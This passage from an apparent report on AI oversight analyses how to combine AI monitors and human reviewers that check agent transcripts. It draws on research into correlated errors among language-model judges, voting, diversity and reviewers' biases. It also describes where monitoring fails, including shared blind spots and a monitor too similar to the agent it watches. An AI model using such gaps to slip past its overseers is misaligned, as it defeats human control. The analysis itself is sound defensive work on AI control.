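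Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) argue instead, in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, that the usual way of producing combinations leaves statistical tests with too little power to detect a real advantage, and that more efficient estimation avoids the problem. Evidence from *The Simulacrum* (2026) favours the older explanation. Its neural network learns to produce the combined forecast directly, rather than making forecasts and then estimating weights, yet it beat an equal-weight average in only about 49–59% of cases, depending on the dataset.

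Equal weights are therefore safest when two sources are about equally good and there are few past cases to learn from. But a monitor and a reviewer may be far from equally good. In the example with d′ of 2 and 1, the best weights at ρ = 0.25 reduce the noise variance by 16% compared with equal weights, so they are well worth estimating. *Hybrid Predictive Ensembles* gives a rule of thumb for when a plain average of a person's forecast and an algorithm's is at least as good as the algorithm alone, with accuracy defined as the inverse of mean squared error. If their errors are independent, the average is at least as good when the algorithm is up to three times as accurate as the person. If the covariance of their errors, positive or negative, is no larger than a quarter of the person's error variance, the average is at least as good when the algorithm is up to twice as accurate, and always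 worse when it is more than six times as accurate.

A sensible compromise is to weight each source by its own accuracy and ignore the correlation. In the simulations by Claeskens and colleagues, this performed nearly as well as the best method in both settings. The approach also suits monitoring, where labelled bad cases are scarce. At a base rate of 0.1%, an organisation would have to check about 40,000 transcripts to find 40 bad ones. Synthetic attacks are a cheaper source of labels, if they are realistic enough.

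### How correlated are people and machines?

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured the correlation for one task, naming the object in a noisy photograph. They distorted 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, at four levels of noise to make 4,800 images. They collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. They also ran five image-recognition networks on the images, each with four different amounts of additional training on noisy pictures.

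In their model, the person and the machine each assign a hidden score to every possible label of an image. The correct label has a higher average score than the others, and the two scores for the same label are correlated. The machine reports a probability for all 16 labels. The person reports only one label, usually the one with the highest score, and a confidence rating that depends on that score. The researchers estimated the correlation by fitting the model to images whose correct labels were provided, then used the fitted model to infer the labels of other images from both sets of answers. The people and the machines reviewed the images independently, without seeing each other's answers.

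The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a machine, compared with about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two machines. Some images fooled most of the networks but none of the six people who saw them, and others did the reverse.

Most studies call a person and a machine complementary if together they beat the better of the two working alone. Steyvers and colleagues instead require them to beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. For their model, they derived the same formula for combined d′ in different notation. More correlation between the person and the machine makes the pair less accurate only while the correlation is below the ratio of the weaker source's sensitivity to the stronger one's. Above that ratio, more correlation helps, for the same reason that negative weights help.

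The difference between the two standards is large. The researchers' theoretical predictions used correlations of 0.33 between a person and a machine, 0.62 between people and 0.71 between machines. With these values, a person needs more than 33% of a machine's sensitivity to receive a positive weight beside it, but at least 72% to be a better partner than a second, equally good machine. A machine needs at least 79% of a person's sensitivity to be a better partner than a second person. This is why the researchers found complementarity only in a narrow band of accuracy differences across 320 comparisons. AlexNet, the oldest of the networks, did not always qualify. The band would have limits even if there were no correlation between person and machine. The stricter standard applies when an organisation is deciding whether to pay for a reviewer or run another model, and the weaker one applies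 when it is asking only whether its reviewer adds anything.

These correlations come from photographs and older networks, and the sources used in monitoring may be less diverse. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of φ = 0.41 on safety-related tasks. This can't be compared directly with a ρ of 0.4, because φ is calculated from whether answers are right or wrong, while ρ is calculated from the scores behind them. Under the bell-curve model, a φ of 0.41 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6 if each source is wrong half the time, and to a higher ρ at other error rates. At ρ = 0.6, a weaker reviewer would need more than 60% of the monitor's sensitivity to receive a positive weight.

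### What confidence adds

A fixed weight applies to every case, but a person may be sure about one transcript and guessing about the next. In the photograph study, the person-machine pairs were right on 74.8% of the noisiest images when the model used all its inputs. Accuracy fell to 73.8% without the people's confidence ratings and to 70.1% without the machines' probabilities. The machines' confidence mattered more, probably because the machines gave a probability for every label and people gave only one rating.

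Li and Steyvers, in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, show that a less accurate partner can be more useful if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. They assume that whichever source is more likely to be right, given its confidence, decides each case. Suppose a reviewer is right 70% of the time on every kind of case. One monitor is 75% accurate, and its confidence is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one 64% of the time. A second monitor is 70% accurate, but its confidence is higher for the right answer 92% of the time. By Li and Steyvers's formula, the reviewer reaches 77% accuracy with the first monitor and 84% with the second. When the researchers combined people and networks from the photograph data in this way, actual accuracy closely followed the formula's predictions (a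 correlation of 0.92).

*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to language models. It replaced the Bayesian model with a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each source's answer and multiplies it by the source's confidence in that case. Neuroscientists and three versions of the language model Llama 2 read pairs of abstracts, one from a published study and one with altered results, and picked the one they judged to be real. A model's confidence was the difference between how predictable the two texts were to it. The models were slightly more accurate than the neuroscientists, but adding a human improved every team of models, and pairing a model with a human worked better than pairing it with another model.

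That advantage depended on confidence. When the researchers ignored confidence and combined only the answers, teams with a human no longer reliably beat teams without one. But on the noisy photographs, confidence made no difference to teams with a human, because the networks gave high probabilities to almost everything. Using confidence would likewise not help with a monitor that nearly always reports high confidence.

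Yáñez and colleagues chose models and test cases on which humans and machines performed similarly, because a much weaker partner can add little. The study used Llama 2, which dates from 2023, so it does not show that adding a neuroscientist would still improve on a current model alone.

### Why accurate probabilities are not enough

All these methods learn from cases that both sources have judged and whose correct answers are known. An organisation can't safely skip this step even if both sources are calibrated. A source is *calibrated* if, among all the cases to which it gives a 60% chance of being bad, 60% really are, and likewise for every other probability. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for turning two calibrated probabilities into a yes-or-no answer is, in some situations, less accurate than even the worse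 source, unless the rule essentially always follows the same source.

An invented example shows how this happens. A monitor and a reviewer judge the same 35 cases, six of them bad, and each gives every case either a 60% or a 10% chance of being bad. The table shows two ways their judgements might overlap.

| Monitor's probability | Reviewer's probability | Situation A | Situation B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
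| 60% | 60% | 2 harmless | 3 bad |
| 60% | 10% | 3 bad | 2 harmless |
| 10% | 60% | 3 bad | 2 harmless |
| 10% | 10% | 27 harmless | 3 bad, 25 harmless |

Both sources are perfectly calibrated in both situations. Each gives five cases a 60% probability of being bad, and three of them are. Each gives another 30 cases a 10% probability, and three of those are bad. If either source is used alone to flag every case above 50%, it makes five errors.

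If the organisation averages the two probabilities and flags a case when the result is above 50%, then in situation A it flags only the two harmless cases and misses all six bad ones, making eight errors. In situation B the same rule makes three errors. The "either" rule makes two errors in A and seven in B. Following the more confident source gives the same results as averaging. The organisation cannot tell which situation it is in from either source's own record. It has to look at the outcomes of cases where the two disagreed.

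The theorem rules out a guarantee, but combining can still succeed in ordinary cases, and most real pairs will not be as awkward as situation A. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of extra knowledge that make combination work. The first is that the sources are independent, which an organisation cannot simply assume for a person and a machine. The second is data on how the sources' judgements relate to each other and to the truth. Bates and Granger's weights also need such data, to estimate ρ.

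The one exception is that a calibrated source is always safe to follow when it is completely certain, whatever the other source's probability. An organisation can therefore let the monitor decide by default and allow the reviewer to overrule it only on obvious errors, such as an alarm about a "stolen" password that the reviewer can confirm is a dummy used for testing. High confidence is not enough, because a reviewer who is right 95% of the time when 95% sure may be right much less often when the monitor disagrees.

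## Does adding more AI monitors or more people help?

An organisation with one monitor and one reviewer could add more of either and let the majority decide. The best-known argument for doing so is a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right, that each is right more than half the time, and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to decide correctly than a smaller one (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches 100% as it grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority vote among three is right 78.4% of the time, and a majority vote among nine is right 90.1% of the time.

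If p is below one half, larger groups do worse, and this can happen with monitors that look very accurate. Suppose each monitor flags 40% of bad cases and 1% of harmless ones, and one case in 1,000 is bad. Each monitor is right on 98.9% of all cases but wrong on most of the bad ones. If the monitors err independently, a majority of three flags only 35% of bad cases, and a majority of nine only 27%. Majority voting also removes nearly all false alarms, so the organisation can require fewer votes to flag a case. If one flag out of three is enough, the group catches 78% of bad cases and flags about 3% of harmless ones.

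A pair has no majority when its members disagree, so it needs a tie rule. Breaking ties with a coin toss makes the pair exactly as accurate as the average of its two members, however correlated they are. A third voter would remove ties, but if that voter is a second monitor that always agrees with the first, the reviewer's vote never changes the decision. With monitors that are right 70% of the time and a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 70% of the time. If the monitors disagree on 5% of cases, the reviewer's vote affects the decision only in those cases.

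### How many independent votes a group is worth

Suppose three voters are each right 70% of the time, but 60% of the time all three copy one vote. The majority is then right 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 78.4% = 73.4% of the time, so copying removes most of the gain from voting. Adding more voters who copy in the same way cannot raise this above 82%.

Boland (1989) studied groups in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability r and otherwise votes independently, with probability p of being right. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability (1 − r)p, and a large group overrules the leader only if this exceeds one half. At p = 70%, that requires r to be below about 29%. A large enough group is almost always right if r is below this limit, but above it the group is right only when the leader is. A large team of reviewers who all see the same monitor's verdict could fall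 on either side of the limit. Ladha (1992) treated correlation more generally and showed that a majority can still beat a typical single voter if the average correlation is low enough.

A simple formula converts correlation into a number of votes. If n sources are equally good and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the average of their outputs is as precise as the average of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

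independent sources. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived this result for forecasts, and researchers now apply it to yes-or-no verdicts with φ in place of ρ. Five monitors at ρ = 0.6 are worth 5 ÷ 3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones. As n grows, the figure approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so no number of such monitors is worth more than 1.7.

Under the bell-curve model, averaging the scores of equally sensitive detectors multiplies d′ by the square root of this effective number. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a monitor with d′ = 2 detects 37% of bad cases. Five such monitors at ρ = 0.6 detect 54%, and an unlimited number would detect 60%, which is still less than the 69% that two independent monitors would detect.

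### When voting makes shared errors worse

The effective number measures how precise an average is, but a majority vote can do much worse. In the earlier example, each detector independently misses 5% of easy bad transcripts and 55% of hard ones. The table compares a majority's detection rate in that example with what it would be if every transcript were equally hard.

| Number of detectors | All transcripts equally hard | Half easy, half hard |
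| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 71% |
| 9 | 90% | 69% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 58% |

A majority vote among many detectors almost always catches the easy transcripts and almost always misses the hard ones, so its detection rate falls towards 50%. Each detector catches 45% of the hard transcripts, but the vote discards those flags because they are in the minority. If a single flag were enough, three detectors would catch 92% of all the bad transcripts, but they would also raise more false alarms. For rare and serious misbehaviour, an organisation should therefore be reluctant to let several monitors overrule one that has raised an alarm.

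### What diversity guarantees

Machine-learning researchers call a group of models whose outputs are combined an *ensemble*, and they call the differences among its members *diversity*. Krogh and Vedelsby (1995) showed exactly how diversity helps when the ensemble averages numerical scores. For any single case,

(average score − truth)² = members' average squared error − members' average squared distance from the average score

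The last term is the *ambiguity*. Suppose three monitors score a bad case, whose true value is 1, at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, which average 0.22. The average score is 0.6, and the three scores' squared distances from it are 0.09, 0 and 0.09, which average 0.06. The ensemble's squared error is therefore 0.22 − 0.06 = 0.16.

Ambiguity cannot be negative, so the ensemble always does at least as well as its average member. But it can do worse than its best member, which had a squared error of only 0.01 here, so complementarity is not guaranteed.

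Majority votes lack even this weaker guarantee. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, give an example. If two classifiers are always right and a third is always wrong, the majority is always right. Replacing one of the good classifiers with a copy of the bad one makes the majority always wrong, yet a diversity measure based on how evenly the votes split gives both groups the highest possible score. They studied ten diversity measures in four experiments and came to doubt that the measures were much use for building real ensembles. Durrant and Lim (2020), in *A Diversity-aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy*, ran extensive experiments and disputed the earlier finding that these measures have no clear link with an ensemble's performance.

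Diversity helps a majority on some cases and hurts it on others, as Brown and Kuncheva (2010) showed in *“Good” and “Bad” Diversity in Majority Vote Ensembles*:

majority's error rate = average member's error rate − good diversity + bad diversity

Disagreement among voters is *good diversity* when the majority is right, because the wrong votes do no harm, and *bad diversity* when the majority is wrong, because the right votes are wasted. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority's error rate can be anything from 10% to 60%, depending on how their errors overlap. The values of φ in the table follow from the patterns.

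| How the three voters' answers overlap | φ for each pair | Majority's error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two are right on 90% of cases, none on 10% | −0.25 | 10% |
| Independent errors | 0 | 35% |
| All three always give the same answer | 1 | 40% |
| One is right on 60% of cases, all three on 40% | 0.17 | 60% |

The worst pattern has a much lower error correlation than three identical voters, so a low φ does not by itself show that a vote is safe. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, produced a similar effect with ten language models that judged which of two AI answers was better. They reversed part of the answer key to simulate a subgroup of judges failing together. As they raised the reversed share from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of decisions backed by at least three quarters of the judges fell from 90% to 79%. Yet the correlation among the judges fell from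 0.22 before any reversals to 0.07, so the effective number of votes appeared to rise from 3.4 to 6.0.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, fit these results into one account. For many ways of scoring errors, and with a matching way of combining the outputs, they prove that, apart from unavoidable noise,

expected error = average bias + average variance − diversity

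More diversity helps only if bias and variance stay the same. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over all the training data a model might have received, and *variance* is the error that comes from the particular data it did receive. In one experiment on recognising handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones, but the ensembles of larger networks did better because each network was more accurate.

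They show that combining models of the same kind leaves the models' average bias unchanged, while combining sufficiently different kinds reduces it. So running one monitor five times can remove random variation but not a consistent blind spot. They also prove that, for right-or-wrong verdicts, the effect of diversity on the error rate always depends on the correct answers, so an organisation needs cases with known answers to judge a panel, just as it does for a pair.

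### How similar are language models' mistakes?

Many AI monitors are language models, and different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another set of questions, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. In an extreme case, models from Google and the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

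*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models that compared only models from different developers. When nine models graded other models' answers, they gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and accuracy did not fully explain the difference. A monitor that closely resembles the agent it watches might likewise approve the agent's work too readily.

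Agreement on the same wrong answer matters less for monitors that give yes-or-no verdicts, since two wrong verdicts on a case are always identical. The relevant measure for these monitors is φ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured φ for nine models from seven developers on four tasks. Three tasks involved reasoning about short texts, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. In the fourth, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two AI answers.

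| Task | Average φ | Effective votes | Majority's accuracy | Best single judge's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How two sentences relate (MNLI) | 0.39 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| How two sentences relate (SNLI) | 0.35 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which explanation is more plausible (AlphaNLI) | 0.33 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which AI answer is better (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

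Identifying the best judge requires correct answers to check against, which a labelled sample would provide. On the first task, all nine judges were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation between their errors, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised it to 0.46. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard statistical method to estimate each judge's errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual majority vote and one from judges with independent errors.

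Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors overlap even more. On 400 RewardBench pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.56. Their three votes were equivalent to 1.4 independent votes, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a dataset about the safety of AI answers, the models were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority was right only 68% of the time, because two wrong models outvoted a correct one more often than two correct models outvoted a wrong one.

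Panels sometimes help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping, a panel of 21 judge configurations was more accurate than any single judge, although it was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, choosing different families helped much less, and each of the three most correlated pairs consisted of judges from different developers.

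In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but majority voting could not show which one. Confidence may not show this either. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that when GPT-4.1 and Claude models both got a science question wrong, each tended to give its wrong answer consistently across runs.

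None of these studies measured monitors reading agent transcripts, so an organisation's own monitors may have a φ other than 0.4 or 0.56. The likely causes still apply, since monitors from different companies also learn from similar data and use similar training methods. The studies give good reason to expect that a second monitor will miss many of the cases the first one misses, and to measure how many before paying for a third.

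### A second AI or a person?

Models that make more independent errors can also be less accurate, as Hossain and colleagues' panels show. The strongest models' errors were almost uncorrelated (0.07) with those of small open-weight models. Adding five small models to six strong ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The small models were right just 66% of the time, and the panel of three strong models did better than the mixed panel, at 93.3%.

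People may offer a better combination of accuracy and independence. In Kohli's study, sorting items finely by how much people disagreed about them explained at most about a third of the gap between actual and independent majorities, so many of the models' shared mistakes were on items that people did not find especially hard. Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. But this comparison favours people, because Kohli drew the human votes at random from pooled answers, which removes any consistent habits of individual voters, and because the same pool of people determined the correct answers.

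Adding more people soon stops helping much, as it does with models. In Steyvers and colleagues' photograph study, ρ was about 0.7 between two people and 0.4 between a person and a machine. At those values, an unlimited number of people would be equivalent to 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43, independent sources. One person and one equally sensitive machine would be equivalent to 2 ÷ 1.4, which is also 1.43. An organisation with only reviewers would therefore gain as much from its first good monitor as from any number of additional reviewers.

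However, people are not always so different from models. Shi and colleagues measured a φ of 0.41 between people and models on safety-related tasks, which is about as high as the correlation among Kohli's judges, although the tasks were different. The choice also depends on how good the reviewer is. Five equally sensitive monitors with ρ = 0.6 between them are worth 1.47 independent monitors. A sixth would raise this to 1.50, while a reviewer who is as sensitive as one monitor and has a ρ of 0.3 with each would raise it to 1.83. With the same ρ, a reviewer with half a monitor's sensitivity would add almost nothing, and would need at least 60% to add more than the sixth monitor. The extra monitor is also likely to cost much less and can read every transcript.

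The organisation gets these gains only if it combines the scores with the best weights. In a six-way vote, the reviewer could change the outcome only when the monitors split three to two. If the reviewer is as sensitive as a monitor, the best weight for the reviewer's score in this example is about 2.7 times the weight for each monitor's.

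## Why can seeing the AI's verdict make a reviewer worse?

In sequential review, the reviewer, rather than a fixed rule, combines the monitor's verdict with their own judgement. A perfect reasoner's decisions would be at least as good, on average, with the verdict as without it, because they would know how reliable the monitor is and how far its evidence overlaps with their own, and would ignore a worthless verdict. If real reviewers do worse after seeing a verdict, either they use it badly or they put less work into forming their own view.

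### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose one transcript in 1,000 is bad, and agents delete a log file 20 times as often in bad transcripts as in harmless ones. A reviewer who notices a deletion should put the chance that the transcript is bad at about 2%. If the monitor then flags the transcript because of the same deletion, the reviewer has learned nothing new, and the estimate should stay at 2%. A reviewer who takes the flag as separate evidence of equal strength will multiply the odds by 20 again and arrive at 29%. Treating two sources that share evidence as independent is called *correlation neglect*.

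*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* derives the conditions under which this mistake outweighs the value of the AI's information. In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity, such as how much damage an agent's actions would do. The person and the AI each have some of many small clues about the answer, and each averages its own clues into an estimate. The clues are equally informative and have independent errors. An estimate's *precision* is 1 divided by the variance of its error, so it grows with the number of clues. The person's precision is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and τ₀ is the precision of the best guess without any clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person also has.

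When the cost of an error is its square, the effect of showing the AI's estimate splits exactly into two parts:

person's error alone − person's error with the AI = marginal value − behavioural penalty

The marginal value is what a perfect reasoner would gain from the AI's estimate. The behavioural penalty is the average squared distance between the person's conclusion and the one a perfect reasoner would draw from the same information. Seeing the AI's estimate does harm when the penalty is larger than the marginal value.

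A person with correlation neglect weights the prior guess, their own estimate and the AI's estimate by their precisions, as if all three were independent. With T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A, this person's average squared error is

1 ÷ T + 2λτ_A ÷ T²

The first term is the error they would make if the sources were independent, and the second is the error the overlap adds. The person alone has an error of 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_H), and the AI alone has an error of 1 ÷ (τ₀ + τ_A).

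If λ is below one half, most of the AI's clues are new to the person, and seeing its estimate always helps. If λ is above one half, seeing the estimate helps only when the AI's precision, τ_A, exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has about two thirds of the AI's clues (λ = 0.67). Seeing the estimate then makes the person worse if τ_A is below 0.68. Between 0.68 and about 1.10, the person with the AI does better than either alone. Above 1.10, the AI does best alone. The table gives the average squared error at one point in each range.

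| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who counts shared clues twice | Perfect reasoner with both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

In the first row, a perfect reasoner would gain 0.017 from the AI's estimate, but double-counting causes a loss of 0.024. In the last row, the AI's estimate helps the person, but their combined result is still worse than the AI's own answer.

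In this example, the middle range disappears once λ reaches 0.75. Above that, the organisation should use the person alone until the AI becomes more precise than the person, and then the AI alone. Better AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap. If each new AI draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share of its clues that the person already knows stays about the same. That share changes if the AI gains access to new kinds of evidence or if people shift their attention to other evidence.

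The model leaves out a good deal. The person in it knows exactly how precise each source is and makes only one mistake, whereas real reviewers may also be overconfident or distrust algorithms. Real reviewers may also learn over time how often a monitor repeats what they have already noticed, and people in the perceptual experiment described earlier did adjust for correlation. The researchers leave measuring λ in real work to others. Perhaps most importantly, the person in the model examines the same clues whether or not an AI is present, so the model leaves out the possibility that the AI makes reviewers careless.

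### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested how 227 radiologists used an AI's predictions. The radiologists read chest X-rays of past patients, estimated the probability that a condition was present, and decided whether to recommend follow-up. They read some X-rays with the AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history (doctors' notes, vital signs and laboratory results), some with both and some with neither. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and did not use the clinical history. The researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

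The researchers ran the experiment in three ways. Most radiologists read different patient cases under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same case. A third group of 35 read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it. Results were similar across the three designs, which makes it unlikely that memory or practice explains them.

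The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and the best combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have beaten 86% of them. Yet seeing the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, even though it moved their probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The average concealed gains and losses. The AI's predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. They also did harm when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent. To explain this pattern, the researchers fitted the formula

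log odds with the AI = b × AI's evidence + d × radiologist's own log odds

A perfect reasoner would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only what the AI added to their own reading. In the best-fitting version, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, and radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own. With b at 0.26, AI evidence that would multiply the odds by 10 on its own multiplied the radiologists' odds by only about 1.8.

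Seeing the AI's verdict can move a reviewer in the wrong direction if the reviewer ignores how much of the evidence behind it they have already seen. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who sees a shadow on the X-ray puts the probability at 60%. The AI, using the same X-ray, gives 30%. A radiologist who treats this as independent evidence will become more suspicious, because 30% is well above the usual 10%. But the AI's estimate reflects the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's, so it is probably a reason to become less suspicious. In the experiment, radiologists raised their probabilities on average when the AI's was between 20% and 60%, where a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who only under-reacts still moves in the right direction, which is better than not moving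 at all.

The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap would shift the judgment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those, the AI raised the average error by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1. In 25.1%, ignoring the overlap would shift the judgment in the right direction without going too far, and the error fell by 0.095. In the other 52.4%, the shift would be in the right direction but could go too far, and the error rose by 0.032. Across all assessments, these changes nearly cancel out.

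The researchers then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI, a radiologist without the AI, or a radiologist with it. They estimated that radiologists treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a miss, and they valued a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a sign of fluid or other material in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. If misses are costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI would decide the cases in which it was confident and leave the rest to radiologists. Radiologists who reasoned perfectly should instead see the AI's prediction in most cases once misses are expensive.

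This division depends on the particular AI and on how people used it. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a stronger AI could decide more cases alone. Also, 48% of the radiologists did improve on average when they saw the predictions. An organisation could not easily have picked them in advance, because neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit. Agarwal and colleagues think their findings may apply to other classification tasks, but they leave open whether the same holds for generative AI, which can give explanations and answer questions.

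### Anchoring and automation bias

A verdict can also influence a reviewer before they have weighed any evidence. *Anchoring* is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one receives and adjust too little afterwards. In an experiment in *Bias by Necessity* (2026), people saw a high or low number either before or after reading background information, and then made an estimate. Their estimates were on average 51% of the way from that number to the true value when the number came first, and 68% of the way when it came after the background information.

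In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) looked for anchoring among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their accuracy overall and influenced their final estimates nearly as much as their own first estimates did. The researchers interpret this influence as anchoring, but a perfect reasoner would also give weight to a useful AI. The AI's influence grew under time pressure, which could also be reasonable, because the experts' own estimates were worse when they had to hurry. Clearer evidence of harm is that about 7% of the time, experts abandoned a correct first estimate after seeing a wrong one from the AI. Some of these reversals might have happened without the AI, since experts do not always give the same estimate twice.

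Accepting wrong output in this way is an error of *commission*, one form of automation bias. The other form is an error of *omission*, in which the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Errors of commission can be common even in tasks that people do well alone. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified samples by their mix of dark and light cells. On the type of sample for which the simulated AI gave wrong advice, participants made errors 4% of the time without the AI and 32–35% of the time with it.

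AI advice may also make people less willing to admit doubt. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), when no money was at stake, participants declined to answer 35% of the time without advice and 1% of the time with AI advice. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice only to 7%, although it also made people more willing to overrule the AI, and so more accurate. If a pipeline relies on reviewers to pass doubtful transcripts to a specialist, reviewers who see the monitor's verdict may pass on fewer of them.

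### Searching less because someone else has looked

Reviewers may also search less carefully when they know that another check exists. Psychologists call the tendency to work less hard when others share the task *social loafing*. A second inspector may assume that the first has found any serious defect, while the first relies on the second to catch anything missed. Mammography readers face the same temptation when they know that a colleague will read the same images. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) write in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that more than two decades of research has found that people use a support system's output as a shortcut instead of searching for other relevant information.

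A small drop in a reviewer's effort can greatly reduce what they add if it is concentrated on the transcripts the monitor missed. In the earlier example of a monitor that catches 80% of bad transcripts and a reviewer who catches 60%, the "either" rule catches 92%. If the reviewer relaxes equally on all transcripts and catches only 40%, the pair still catches 88%. But if the reviewer searches properly only when the monitor has raised a flag, and catches just 10% of the bad transcripts it missed, the pair catches 82%, only two points more than the monitor alone. Hiding the monitor's verdicts would prevent this selective neglect, but a reviewer who knows the monitor exists might still make less effort overall.

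How often people agree with an AI in real use is a poor guide to how much effort they put into checking it. Agudo and colleagues cite officials in Catalonia who use RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although only about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. They may be rubber-stamping its ratings, but they may also be right to accept most of the low-risk ones. Time is a more direct but still imperfect measure of effort. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, the AI slowed radiologists by about 4%, so faster work alone doesn't explain why it failed to improve their accuracy. But those radiologists knew that researchers were studying their readings, and someone who reads mostly harmless transcripts every day may behave differently.

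### When each reviewer follows the last

Adding more reviewers may not help if each one sees the earlier verdicts. Suppose that bad and harmless cases are equally common, and that each reviewer's own evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. If the first two reviewers call a transcript harmless, a third whose own evidence suggests that it is bad should still call it harmless, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. The third reviewer would give that verdict whatever their own evidence, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position. The harmless verdicts will accumulate, but only the first two reflect independent evidence. Economists call this an *information cascade*.

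In this example, the first two reviewers are both wrong 9% of the time, and everyone after them repeats the mistake. If the first two disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the next two can start a cascade in the same way. The ninth reviewer in the chain is right 84% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote among nine people who judge separately. A longer chain can't do better than 84.5%.

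A cascade can form even when each reviewer makes the best decision available to them and none would do better by ignoring the others. The loss arises because later reviewers can't tell from the earlier verdicts what evidence each person had. The same can happen when a monitor's verdict passes through several investigators, each of whom reads the previous one's conclusion. An organisation can reduce the problem by having each investigator record what they found, and how strongly it points either way, before seeing anyone else's conclusion.

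### Does it help to judge first?

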